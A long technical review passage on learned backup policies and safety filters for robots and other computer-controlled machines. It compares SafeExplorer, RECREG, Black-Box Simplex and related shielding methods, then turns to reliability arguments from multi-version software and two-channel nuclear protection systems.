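These rates are rough. They imply about 170 falls for HalfCheetah, 1,430 for Ant and 2,790 for Go1 in the runs with the full method, but training runs averaged only 15, 866 and 830 falls. Each entry in the table comes from a single run, which could be unusual, and the researchers describe the Go1 failure rate as an upper bound.

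They think Ant's backup is weak because its training penalised large motor commands, which taught it to avoid the forceful corrections that a robot balancing in three dimensions often needs. They have not tested this by training a version without the penalty. They kept the weak backup deliberately, because real recovery policies will also have limits that training can't remove.

### How a weak backup can keep the task policy from learning

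On Ant, the standard learner with no backup fell about 37,600 times in 8 million steps. Two methods that used the recovery policy fell more, about 52,000 and 55,200 times, and their task policies learned almost nothing.

Daneshmand and colleagues blame a feedback cycle. The task policy leaves the safe region, the backup takes over and often fails, and the task policy learns so little from this that it soon leaves the safe region again.

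These methods make the problem worse by recording the result of the backup's action as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. Suppose Ant's task policy proposes a lunge, and the backup steadies the robot instead. The methods then record the robot staying upright as a result of the lunge. PPO, the learning algorithm, relies on its data coming from the policy it is updating, so the false record leads it to update the task policy in the wrong direction.

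One of the two methods took this recording rule from Recovery RL. But Daneshmand and colleagues replaced Recovery RL's learning algorithm with PPO, and its safety critic with the boundary of a safe region that grows during training. Recovery RL's original learning algorithm can use such records without this problem, so the result on Ant is evidence against the combination they tested, not against Recovery RL as a whole.

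SafeExplorer uses the same backup and the same growing safe region as these two methods. It breaks the cycle by learning from recoveries in a different way:

- When it adjusts the task policy, it leaves out the actions that the backup took. The outcome of a recovery still affects how it judges the task policy's earlier actions.
- It assigns a value to each recovery from what actually happened, instead of relying on a learned estimate.
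- The task policy learns to imitate the backup's actions, but only from recoveries that brought the robot back to the safe region. This is the outcome gate.

The gate mattered most on Ant. All ten runs of SafeExplorer reached the target score, while versions without the gate reached it in at most two runs out of ten. Even with the backup switched off, the task policy scored about ten times as much as the standard learner and fell 90 times during the evaluation, compared with 939 falls for the standard learner.

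Training without a backup also prevented some falls on Ant. Constrained policy optimization, which trains a single policy with a limit on falls, had 838 falls there, about as many as SafeExplorer's 866. But it earned less than half the reward, and on Go1 it had more than twice as many falls as the standard learner.

None of the paper's theorems bounds the number of falls, so the evidence for safety is empirical, and all of it comes from simulation. The main theorem is that leaving out the backup's actions gives, on average, the correct direction for improving the combined system, assuming the backup and the boundary stay fixed during each update. The practical algorithm only approximates this, though one source of error shrinks as the data batches get larger.

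### When rescuing most lost cases isn't enough

Daneshmand and colleagues used a stricter measure with a fourth robot, the two-legged Walker2D. They collected 200 states from which the robot nearly always fell within about 20 steps without help. They defined a backup's catch rate as the share of these states from which the backup saves the robot. Then they trained task policies with backups of different quality.

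| Backup | Average falls in training |
|---|---|
| Catches 97% | 9,634 |
| None | 37,954 |
| Catches 72% | 120,080 |
| Catches 58% | 115,608 |

A backup that rescued the robot from 72% of nearly hopeless states tripled the number of falls, probably because the total depends on how often the robot needs rescuing as well as how often a rescue succeeds. The task policies with the weaker backups earned almost no reward, so they never learned to walk and kept needing rescue. A backup can therefore do better than the task policy from every handover state and still cause more accidents if it stops the task policy from improving.

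Walker2D's catch rates can't be compared with Ant's 91.3% because Ant's figure covers every time the robot left its safe region, and some of those states may not have been dangerous. A backup with a catch rate of 72% could score well above 72% by Ant's measure.

The researchers recommend measuring a backup's catch rate before training any task policy with it. On Walker2D, the catch rate predicted which backups would help, while the score each backup earned in its own training did not. The timing of the handover also mattered. With a badly chosen handover boundary, 61% of falls happened in attempts where the backup never got control.

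### Why a new task policy needs new tests

The Ant results show how much a backup's reliability depends on the task policy. The same recovery policy failed in 8.7% of handovers from one task policy and in 29.6% from the other. The second task policy also left the safe region about twice as often, so about seven times as many recoveries failed. Daneshmand and colleagues suggest that the outcome gate steers the task policy towards states from which the weak backup can recover.

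This makes it hard to choose training data for the backup. Engineers who train the backup before the task policy have to guess which states it will need to recover from. In Ant's recovery training, the robot always started face up, but a task policy that is still learning can also leave it upside down. Data from ordinary operation contain few examples of such states, because a reasonably good task policy rarely reaches them.

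Handovers become even rarer as the task policy improves. By the end of training with SafeExplorer, the HalfCheetah and Ant agents had almost stopped using their backups. This is good for safety overall, but it leaves little new evidence of how reliable the backup is, and the few remaining handovers may happen in the most unusual states. Updating the task policy can also change which states lead to a handover, and earlier tests of the backup may not cover the new ones.

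### How many successful calls are enough?

Suppose a backup fails with probability p each time it takes over. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with n successes at the 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is about p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 calls without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Supporting a claim that the backup fails less than once in 1,000 calls takes about 3,000 calls without a failure. If one call fails, it takes about 4,700 calls in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

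A simulator can easily supply this many calls. Ant produced 16,366 handovers in a single training run. Collecting them on the road is much harder. If a car's switch hands over on one drive in 10,000, then 3,000 handovers take 30 million drives. Engineers can provoke handovers on a test track instead, but they must then show that these resemble the ones that will occur in traffic.

Running many tests can't make up for using handovers that don't resemble those in service. With 16,366 handovers, the sampling error in Ant's recovery rate is only about half a percentage point, but using a different task policy changed the rate by 21 points.

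Engineers can make their tests less dependent on one task policy by dividing the possible handover states into regions and testing each separately. If the backup fails less than once in 1,000 calls in every region, its failure rate is also below that for any mixture of regions. Showing this for ten regions takes about 30,000 calls without a failure for 95% confidence in each result separately, or about 53,000 for 95% confidence in all ten at once. This method still assumes that the tests within each region are representative.

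Small tests give only a rough estimate of a backup's failure rate. If a backup rescues a robot from 97% of 200 test states, its true failure rate from such states could be nearly 6%, twice the measured 3%. A test of this size was enough to identify a useful backup for Walker2D, but it could not show that a backup fails only once in 1,000 attempts.

### RECREG: what a guarantee would require

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) set out to add the guarantees that Recovery RL lacked. They train the task policy to maximise reward and, at the same time, train the backup to minimise the chance of ever breaking a safety rule. They don't discount distant violations, so a violation 100 steps away counts as much as one at the next step.

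Goodall and Belardinelli define a policy's probabilistic safe set as all the states from which its chance of ever breaking the rule is below some limit ε. For a backup, this is a recoverable set that allows a small risk. The largest such set contains every state from which at least one policy could keep the risk below ε, so it is the counterpart of the viable states. They prove that a backup that fully minimises the undiscounted risk achieves this largest set. In principle, then, training could produce a backup that meets the limit from every state where any policy could.

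The rules can also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot might be forbidden to handle food after touching chemicals unless it has cleaned its gripper. The system records which of these events have occurred and includes that record in the state.

At each step, the switch calculates how likely a violation would be if the task policy took its proposed action and the backup then took over. It allows the action only if this risk is below that step's allowance. The allowances for all steps must add up to no more than ε. For example, if the designers accept a 1% chance of a violation in a 100-step episode, they can allow 0.01% per step. The 1% limit then holds for the whole episode, provided that the switch calculates every risk correctly and the backup meets the limit from every starting state.

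Calculating such small risks is the difficult part. By the 3/n rule, confirming by trial alone that one action in one state has a risk of at most 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli describe three ways to obtain these risks, each with a different guarantee.

| How the system obtains the risks | Kind of guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the exact probability of every outcome | The risk stays below the limit from the start of training | The known probabilities are correct |
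| It estimates the probabilities from data and looks a limited number of steps ahead | Statistical, so it holds with high probability | The data are sufficient and representative |
| It learns a safety critic directly, without a model | Asymptotic: the critic converges to the correct values | Training continues long enough |

The theory mainly covers problems with a finite list of states and actions, where a computer can store a separate value for each. Camera images vary too much for that. For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3, a learning system that predicts the results of actions with a neural network, much as earlier safety filters used Gaussian-process models. The guarantee then holds only if the network's predicted probabilities match the real ones. They report that their experiments on finite problems agree with the theory, and that the DreamerV3 version reliably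 reduced violations compared with similar methods. The DreamerV3 result is empirical evidence, like the results for SEVI and SafeExplorer.

The asymptotic guarantee is the weakest of the three for a machine already in use. It implies that the critic will eventually be right but doesn't limit the number of failed recoveries before then, so a robot that learns this way on real hardware could fall many times.

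## Can a system be safe with a backup that nobody trusts?

The evidence that a learned backup is safe is usually a failure count rather than a proof, and that count can change when the task policy does. To avoid relying on such a backup for safety, engineers can check every plan it produces and let the task policy act only while a checked plan is in reserve. Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools, and this is the one that assumes nothing about the backup's safety.

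The simplest design for a safe system with an untrusted backup is the Black-Box Simplex architecture from 2021. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, summarises it in two pages. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, or machines controlled by computers.) Both the task policy and the backup are called "black boxes" because the safety argument uses no information about how either works.

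### One cycle, with a faulty backup

A decision module does the work of the monitor and the switch. It also stores one plan, which is a list of commands for the coming time steps. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The task policy proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a plan that begins with this command and then tries to bring the machine to safety.
3. The decision module uses its model to work out where the plan leads. It accepts the plan only if the machine would stay within its safety limits throughout, and also afterwards if it repeated the last command for ever.
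4. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. After a rejection, the stored plan stays.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command from the list. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and the machine repeats it.

The task policy is in control whenever the module accepts a plan, because the plan begins with the task policy's command. After a rejection, the machine follows the older plan until the module accepts a new one.

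Suppose the car from the earlier examples is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², but its backup is now a neural network that sometimes outputs nonsense. At 72 m from the wall, the network outputs a plan to hold speed for a tenth of a second and then brake. The car would start braking at 69 m and needs 56.25 m to stop, so the module accepts the plan. At 69 m, the network malfunctions and outputs a plan to hold speed and then accelerate. The module rejects this plan because the simulated car hits the wall, and the real car starts braking, following the stored plan.

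A tenth of a second later, the network works again. The car is now 66.04 m from the wall at 29.2 m/s. The network proposes to hold that speed for one step and then brake, which would leave 9.83 m to spare, so the module accepts and the task policy is back in control. The malfunction caused only one brief touch of the brakes. If the network had never recovered, the car would have stopped 12.75 m from the wall and stayed there.

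### Why the proof needs nothing from the backup

Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, call a plan that passes a perfect check "permanently safe". They prove by induction that the stored plan is permanently safe at every step:

- It is at the start, because the engineers supply a first plan that is permanently safe.
- It still is after each decision, because a correct module replaces the stored plan only with another permanently safe one.
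- It still is after the machine carries out a command, because the definition covers every disturbance that the model allows. Wherever the first command takes the machine, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from there.

The machine therefore never breaks a safety limit, whatever the task policy and the backup output. The engineers must still provide the first plan, but this is much easier than providing a verified backup. For a parked car, the first plan can be to stay parked, while a verified backup must work from every state the task policy is allowed to reach.

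A module that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, and the car would never leave its parking space. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. It says that the task policy keeps control at every step if three more conditions hold:

- after each command from the task policy, some permanently safe plan exists;
- the backup always finds such a plan when there is one;
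- the decision module accepts every permanently safe plan.

A real system is unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. A learned backup will miss some good plans, and a cautious module will reject others. Each failure takes control from the task policy unnecessarily, but the safety theorem still holds.

The first condition is also stricter than it looks, because a plan is a fixed list of commands that doesn't adjust to disturbances. Suppose gusts can push a drone sideways at up to 0.5 m/s, and the drone must stay within 1 m of the centreline. An uncorrected push can move it 1 m in two seconds, so a plan can pass only if it lands the drone within that time. A controller that reacts to the drone's position could keep it within the limit indefinitely. The architecture can therefore reject commands from which an ordinary feedback controller could recover.

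### Twelve robots and fifteen fighter jets

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In both, the machines start evenly spaced around a circle, and the task policy's commands would make them collide in the middle.

In one simulation, twelve robots had to swap sides. Both policies chose commands by solving an optimisation problem at every step, using a solver that was not guaranteed to find a good solution. The robots followed stored plans for parts of their routes, and all reached their targets without a collision.

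The other simulation uses F-16 aircraft, each with 16 state variables. The backup uses neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks compress a large table of turning advice for one aircraft meeting another. The researchers had each aircraft run the networks against every other aircraft, and produced plans by repeatedly simulating the result. Sheikhi and colleagues report that two aircraft collided when the networks controlled them directly. When the decision module checked each plan, fifteen aircraft crossed the circle while keeping the required 1,500 ft apart, and ended up flying in a pattern similar to a roundabout.

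The F-16 runs clearly show that a system can be safe even when its backup is unsafe. The module accepts plans that only just meet the limit, so with real aircraft, engineers would have to set a wider limit to allow for errors in the measured positions. The theorem already implies safety when its assumptions hold, so it is more informative that the aircraft still had enough freedom to cross the circle.

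### What checking costs

If the model has no uncertainty, the module can check a plan with a single simulation. If the model includes gusts or unknown friction, the module has to compute a reachable set, which contains every state the machine might be in at each step. This takes more computation and makes the module more cautious. If the car's brakes might deliver anything from 7 to 9 m/s², the module must assume 7, so the car needs 64.3 m to stop from 30 m/s instead of the 56.25 m it would need at 8 m/s². *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that one earlier filter that used reachable sets intervened about five times as often as a filter that steps in only when it has to.

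The computing time depends heavily on the machine being controlled. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), checking a backup manoeuvre took an average of 2.6 milliseconds for a simulated car with eight state variables and no uncertainty. A robot arm that touches and moves objects is much harder to simulate. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026), the check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when the arm's first proposed movement passed, and 5 to 8 seconds when it failed and the system had to simulate alternatives. The arm makes a new decision every quarter of a second, so the check was too slow to use in real time on the computer used.

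In Black-Box Simplex, if the module runs out of time, it stops checking and follows the stored plan, so a slow check is not dangerous in itself. But if this happens often, the task policy is rarely in control, and Sheikhi and colleagues say the architecture is then unsuitable. With the robots, they tried blending the two policies' commands instead of switching completely, which reduced the loss of performance.

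### What engineers must trust instead

Removing the backup from the trusted base makes the decision module more complex. The module has to simulate whole plans or compute reachable sets, whereas in the traditional design it might compare one number with a threshold. Any bug that lets it accept an unsafe plan invalidates the proof. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge this added complexity as the main trade-off.

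The model and the estimate of the machine's current state must also be accurate, or the module will check a plan for a situation the machine isn't in. Sheikhi and colleagues point out that traditional proofs also assume an accurate model. They suggest running the two controllers on separate hardware, because the machine must also carry out the stored plan on time even if a controller crashes.

Engineers also have to trust the argument that the end of each plan is safe for ever. This seems easy for a car that has stopped at the side of the road. For the twelve robots, the module checks that straight lines drawn from their final positions, in their directions of travel, don't cross. As Sheikhi and colleagues describe it, this test has a gap. Two robots could be moving along parallel lines closer together than the required separation, with the faster one well behind. Their lines never cross,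 but the faster robot will come too close as it overtakes. The gap may not have mattered in the experiment, where the backup pushes the robots outwards and apart, but the theorem requires a test with no exceptions.

Checking plans instead of verifying the backup is worthwhile when checking is easier. It also lets engineers retrain or replace the backup without a new proof, because the decision module stays the same.

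### When a bad backup becomes dangerous

As long as the trusted base is correct, a bad backup affects only performance. Its bad plans never reach the motors, and if it produces no good ones, the machine finishes its stored plan and waits.

Once the trusted base contains an error, the quality of the backup matters for safety again. Suppose a lorry pulls out onto a stretch of road that the model treated as empty. The car's stored plan is now unsafe, so the car needs a new one, and a good backup is more likely to find one in time. Similarly, if the module wrongly accepts one in 10,000 unsafe plans, a backup that proposes a hundred times as many unsafe plans will get a hundred times as many accepted.

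Waiting can also become dangerous. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest that a group of fixed-wing aircraft could end each plan by flying in separate circles, which gives people time to step in. The circles are safe only until the fuel runs out. If the backup never produces another acceptable plan, somebody has to bring the aircraft down before then.

### Scoring an action is a weaker test

Many systems with learned backups use a safety critic to score the next action, as Recovery RL does, and never check a plan. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, S2C, in which a four-legged robot plays a game against an opponent. The robot has to reach a line, or stop the opponent from reaching one, without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision.

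Wu and colleagues first train a backup, a critic and a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. During the game, the system looks for an action that the critic rates as safe and that is as close as possible to the task policy's proposal. If it finds none within a fixed number of steps, the backup takes over.

After a rejection, Black-Box Simplex follows a plan that passed a check at an earlier step. S2C instead switches to a backup that nobody has checked from the current state, and it does so when the critic has found no acceptable action. The switch may come early enough for the backup to succeed, but the system has no separate evidence of this.

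S2C stayed free of violations in 90.0% of simulated games when both robots had the same goal, and in 87.9% when one attacked and the other defended. Against a person, the real robot avoided violations in eight of ten games as attacker and nine of ten as defender. These are good results against opponents trying to win, and most of the methods Wu and colleagues compared did worse, but about one game in ten still ended in a violation. Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter would keep the robot safe without making it easier to beat, but they have no such guarantee for the learned filter.

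Bolla's experiments suggest one reason scores can fall short. The task policy in these simulations is a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements. Its output is partly random, so it can propose 16 different movements from the same state. Bolla trained critics to predict which movements would break a safety rule, such as knocking over the wrong object, and measured how often they gave an unsafe case a higher risk than a safe one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

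When the cases came from many different states, the critics scored up to 0.864, but a critic that saw only the state, and not the proposed movement, scored just as high. When the critics had to compare movements from the same state, they scored only 0.551 to 0.560. They could recognise a dangerous situation but could hardly tell which movement would avoid it.

An exact simulation of each movement did much better. On one set of tasks, it raised the share of runs without a violation from 70.5% to 94.0%. If all 16 movements failed the check, the system also tried two simple backup motions, lifting the arm or lifting it away from the nearest object. With an exact check, even these very crude backups were enough for most of the benefit. A version that simulated only these two whenever the task policy's first choice failed scored 3.5 percentage points lower than the full system on the same tasks.

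Bolla's system looks only half a second ahead and doesn't require the arm to end in a safe state, so it lacks the guarantee of Black-Box Simplex. The critics might improve with better data. Only 1,641 of their 46,202 training examples came from states that had both safe and unsafe movements to compare.

### Which recent systems check the whole plan?

Several recent systems check complete plans. In model predictive shielding, the system simulates one step of the task policy followed by the backup's whole manoeuvre. It takes the step only if the manoeuvre ends in a set of states where a controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that this final set can be small and simple in a closely related method, because planning ahead enlarges the region from which the machine can reach it.

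Such a check can stop a task policy that was doing nothing dangerous. Kim, Menon and colleagues simulated a robot traveling along a hallway that an obstacle repeatedly swept through. The backup policy moved the robot into a side pocket. At every step, model predictive shielding checked whether the robot could still retreat if the backup took over one step later. It kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and the robot never reached its goal.

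A method called gatekeeper also tries later handover times, and accepts the task policy's action if any of them works. It let the robot wait for the obstacle to pass and then move on to the goal. The task policy kept control for 87.5% of the steps, compared with 55.3% under model predictive shielding. Kim and colleagues prove that, with the same backup and model, gatekeeper accepts the task policy in every state where model predictive shielding does. Running gatekeeper's simulations in parallel made it about as fast as model predictive shielding.

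*ISAACS* (2022), by Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, applies the check to a learned backup that it calls "untrusted". The system simulates one action from the task policy and then the backup's response, and computes reachable sets around that path. If the sets contain no violation, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the machine follows the last path that passed, with a tracking controller to correct for disturbances. This avoids the problem the drone had with fixed lists of commands.

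The gameplay filter, which Nguyen and colleagues built for four-legged robots, replaces the reachable sets with a single simulation. The learned backup controls the simulated robot to keep it safe, while a second network selects the disturbances most likely to make it fail. The simulation runs in real time on a model with 36 state variables, so complex machines don't always have to rely on scores. But if the second network misses the worst disturbance, the filter can approve an action that leads to a fall.

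The model can also be learned. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) uses overhead camera images to park simulated cars and lorries with trailers. A neural network predicts how the vehicle will move, and the system adds a margin for error based on 1,000 recorded journeys. It checks each plan together with a final stop, and if it rejects the plan, it keeps the last approved one. The margin should cover the true motion at least 95% of the time, although choosing among many candidate plans can reduce that coverage.

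JEPA-Shield had no violations in 288 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. A version that used a learned safety score instead had violations in 12.5% to 41.7% of trials, depending on the parking task. The comparison favours checking but doesn't isolate its effect, because the version with the score only penalised risky plans, while JEPA-Shield blocked them.

| System | What it examines before acting | What runs after a rejection |
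|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Simplex | The whole plan, including its end state | The last accepted plan |
| Model predictive shielding | One task step and the backup's whole manoeuvre | The backup |
| gatekeeper | The same, for several handover times | The backup |
| ISAACS | The backup's whole manoeuvre, under all modelled disturbances | The last approved manoeuvre |
| Gameplay filter | The backup's whole manoeuvre, against one learned adversary | The backup |
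| JEPA-Shield | The whole plan and a final stop, with a margin for error | The last approved plan |
| S2C | A learned score for the next action | The backup, with no check of its plan |

Scoring is still common. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a robot hand uses a critic to choose among actions that lie between the task policy's and the backup's. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026), a simulated one-legged robot switches to a learned backup based on the estimated chance of success from its current state. At the higher of two reported noise levels, the robot had 7.9% more successful runs than with the task policy alone.

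Engineers can also pair a learned score with a backup they do trust. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses a critic to choose between a learned policy and a fallback, and assumes that the fallback provably reaches the goal and stays there. The guarantee depends on this assumption rather than on the critic's accuracy, and it covers reaching the goal but not avoiding violations on the way.

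## Do the task policy and its backup fail together?

A backup is useful only where the task policy would have failed. If each policy fails in 1% of situations, both fail in 0.01% of situations only if the failures are independent, meaning that one policy's failure doesn't change how likely the other is to fail. The failures of two controllers of the same machine are rarely independent, because a state that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

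### Hard states make failures coincide

Suppose a tenth of the states a robot encounters are hard, perhaps because the floor is slippery. Each policy has a 10% chance of failing from a hard state, regardless of whether the other would fail there. Neither policy fails from any other state.

Each policy then fails 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time overall. The chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. If the task policy fails, the state must be hard, so the backup's chance of failing is 10% rather than 1%.

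To write this in general, let θA(x) be the chance that the task policy fails from state x, and θB(x) the chance that the backup does. Their averages over all states are the overall failure rates pA and pB. The chance that both fail is the average of θA × θB, which equals:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when both policies tend to fail from the same states. In the example it is 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009. If the two policies always failed from exactly the same 1% of states, the covariance would be 0.0099 and the backup would never prevent a failure.

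The covariance can also be negative. If the task policy failed only on slippery floors, the backup failed only in narrow corridors, and no narrow corridor had a slippery floor, they would never fail together. Engineers would like a negative covariance, but Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) say in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* that they know of no way to claim one with high confidence for a particular system. They add that estimating the covariance seems as hard as measuring the whole system's failure rate directly.

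The formula comes from research on software diversity, where several teams write the same program in the hope that their versions will fail on different inputs. In that research, θ is the chance that a program picked at random from all those a team might have written fails on a given input. Teams that never communicate can still produce programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

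### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1984 experiment in which Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program reads radar data and checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

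Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two versions failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering data. On two tests, eight versions failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 0° or 180°, but other programmers checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson blame these faults on gaps in the programmers' understanding rather than on the specification.

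Their counts also show that a program's overall failure rate is a poor measure of its value as a backup. Suppose engineers wanted a backup for version 3, which failed 2,297 times.

| Possible backup | Failures in all 1,000,000 tests | Failures when version 3 also failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 52 | 22 |
| Version 25 | 97 | 94 | 0.2 |
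| Version 20 | 936 | 325 | 2 |

Version 25 has the best overall record of these four, but nearly all its failures came on tests that version 3 also failed. Version 22 was the least reliable of all 27 programs, yet it would have been a better backup for version 3 than version 25 would. Still, with a perfect check to detect version 3's failures, version 25 would have reduced them from 2,297 to 94.

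Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the program they studied, whose versions ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines. They say their result doesn't mean multiple versions are useless, only that they are less reliable than the independence assumption predicts. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The Shape of Code reports that later studies replicated the result, and that the proportion of shared faults varied between them.

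### A backup that might be perfect

Engineers can avoid estimating the covariance if the backup is simple enough. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed the argument from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two systems there can shut down the reactor alone. The primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought it plausible that it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less.

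The engineers expressed confidence in the primary system as a probability of failure on demand. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but the regulator later accepted one in 1,000. Testing can support either figure at 99% confidence, but it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure for one in 1,000 and about 46,000 for one in 10,000.

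Assessors can judge the secondary system differently, by how likely it is to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby call a system "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it is in use. They leave aside failures from worn-out parts. Perfection is a stronger property than having a valid proof, because a proof can be valid for the wrong specification. Nobody can be certain that a system is perfect, so assessors give it a probability of imperfection.

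Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and let pB now be the chance that B is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The whole system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is fixed once its engineers have built it, and doesn't change from one demand to the next. If pA and pB are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand.
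4. The chance that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore pA × pB, and the system's chance of failure is at most this.

The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This assumption also removes the covariance, because it replaces B's true chance of failure, which varies with the difficulty of the demand, with a constant that is 0 for a perfect B and 1 for an imperfect one. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so it doesn't matter which demands A is more likely to fail on.

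Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The bound is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. This is an average over two possibilities. If B is perfect, as it is with 99% probability, the system never fails through a design fault in either part. If B is imperfect, the bound assumes that B fails whenever A does, so the system may fail as often as A. If a manufacturer installs identical copies of B in a thousand plants, the copies are either all perfect or all imperfect.

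The argument resembles Sha's case for a simple backup, but Sha's calculation assumed that the two programs fail independently, and this one does not.

### The part that a better backup can't reduce

The product covers only faults inside A or inside B. Both systems can also fail for a common cause, such as a shared sensor or a mistake in the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a cause:

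P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest C = 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and conservative value. With the same pA and pB as before, and ignoring the factor 1 − C because it is so close to 1, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Common causes account for half of this. If the engineers made B ten times less likely to be imperfect, the bound would fall to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Even if B were certain to be perfect, the bound would not fall below 10⁻⁵.

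C also allows for links between the assessors' own beliefs. If they see A fail in a test, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so become less confident in B too. Their estimates of pA and pB would then rise together, and the average of the product would be larger than the product of the averages. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by assigning probability C to the case in which A always fails and B is imperfect. They argue that once C covers the shared causes, assessors can treat their remaining doubts about A and B as separate.

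None of these values was measured. British nuclear guidance recommends 10⁻⁵ as the lowest probability anyone should claim for common-cause faults, which is a judgement about how far to trust assessors. Littlewood and Rushby also acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection. The derivation shows which numbers assessors need, but doesn't make them easier to estimate.

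### Weaker assumptions about beliefs and perfection

C is probably the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, so Littlewood and Povyakalo looked for bounds that don't need it. They ask assessors only for a separate statement about each system, then assume the worst case for how the two are linked.

The resulting bound can be very weak. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that A fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that B has less than a 1% chance of being imperfect. They can then bound the system's chance of failure only at about 5%. The 5% chance that they are wrong about A may coincide with the 5% chance that they are wrong about B, and if they are wrong about both, their claims don't rule out a system that always fails.

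The bound improves greatly if the assessors can also rule out extreme values. If they are certain that A fails less than once in 1,000 demands and that B's probability of imperfection is below 10%, Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula gives a bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Most of the improvement comes from these two claims, so each needs good evidence of its own.

Littlewood and Rushby describe another result, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, that lets assessors multiply their claimed bounds and add their doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is, they can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. They need no assumption about how their beliefs about pA and pB are linked, but the result doesn't limit how often the system might fail if their remaining 15% doubt is justified.

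Tests also can't distinguish a perfect system from one that almost never fails. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a probability of failure on demand below some tiny limit ε. They suggest choosing ε small enough that the system is unlikely to fail in its lifetime. A reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years makes 100 demands, so ε = 10⁻⁴ gives about a 99% chance of no failure.

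If pB is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term doesn't contain pA, because B's rare failures might all occur on demands where A also fails. The choice of ε therefore matters. With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ if ε is 10⁻⁶, but about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ if ε is 10⁻⁴.

A learned backup is too complex to be claimed perfect, and even quasi-perfection is hard to show by testing. By the 3/n rule, showing that a backup fails less than once in a million calls takes about three million calls without a failure. A simulator could supply that many calls, but the result would hold only for the simulator.

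### What changes when one policy hands over to the other

The two systems at Sizewell work in parallel, so either can shut down the reactor even if nobody has noticed that the other has failed. But a recovery policy gets control only if the switch activates it, and it then has to start from whatever state the task policy has left.

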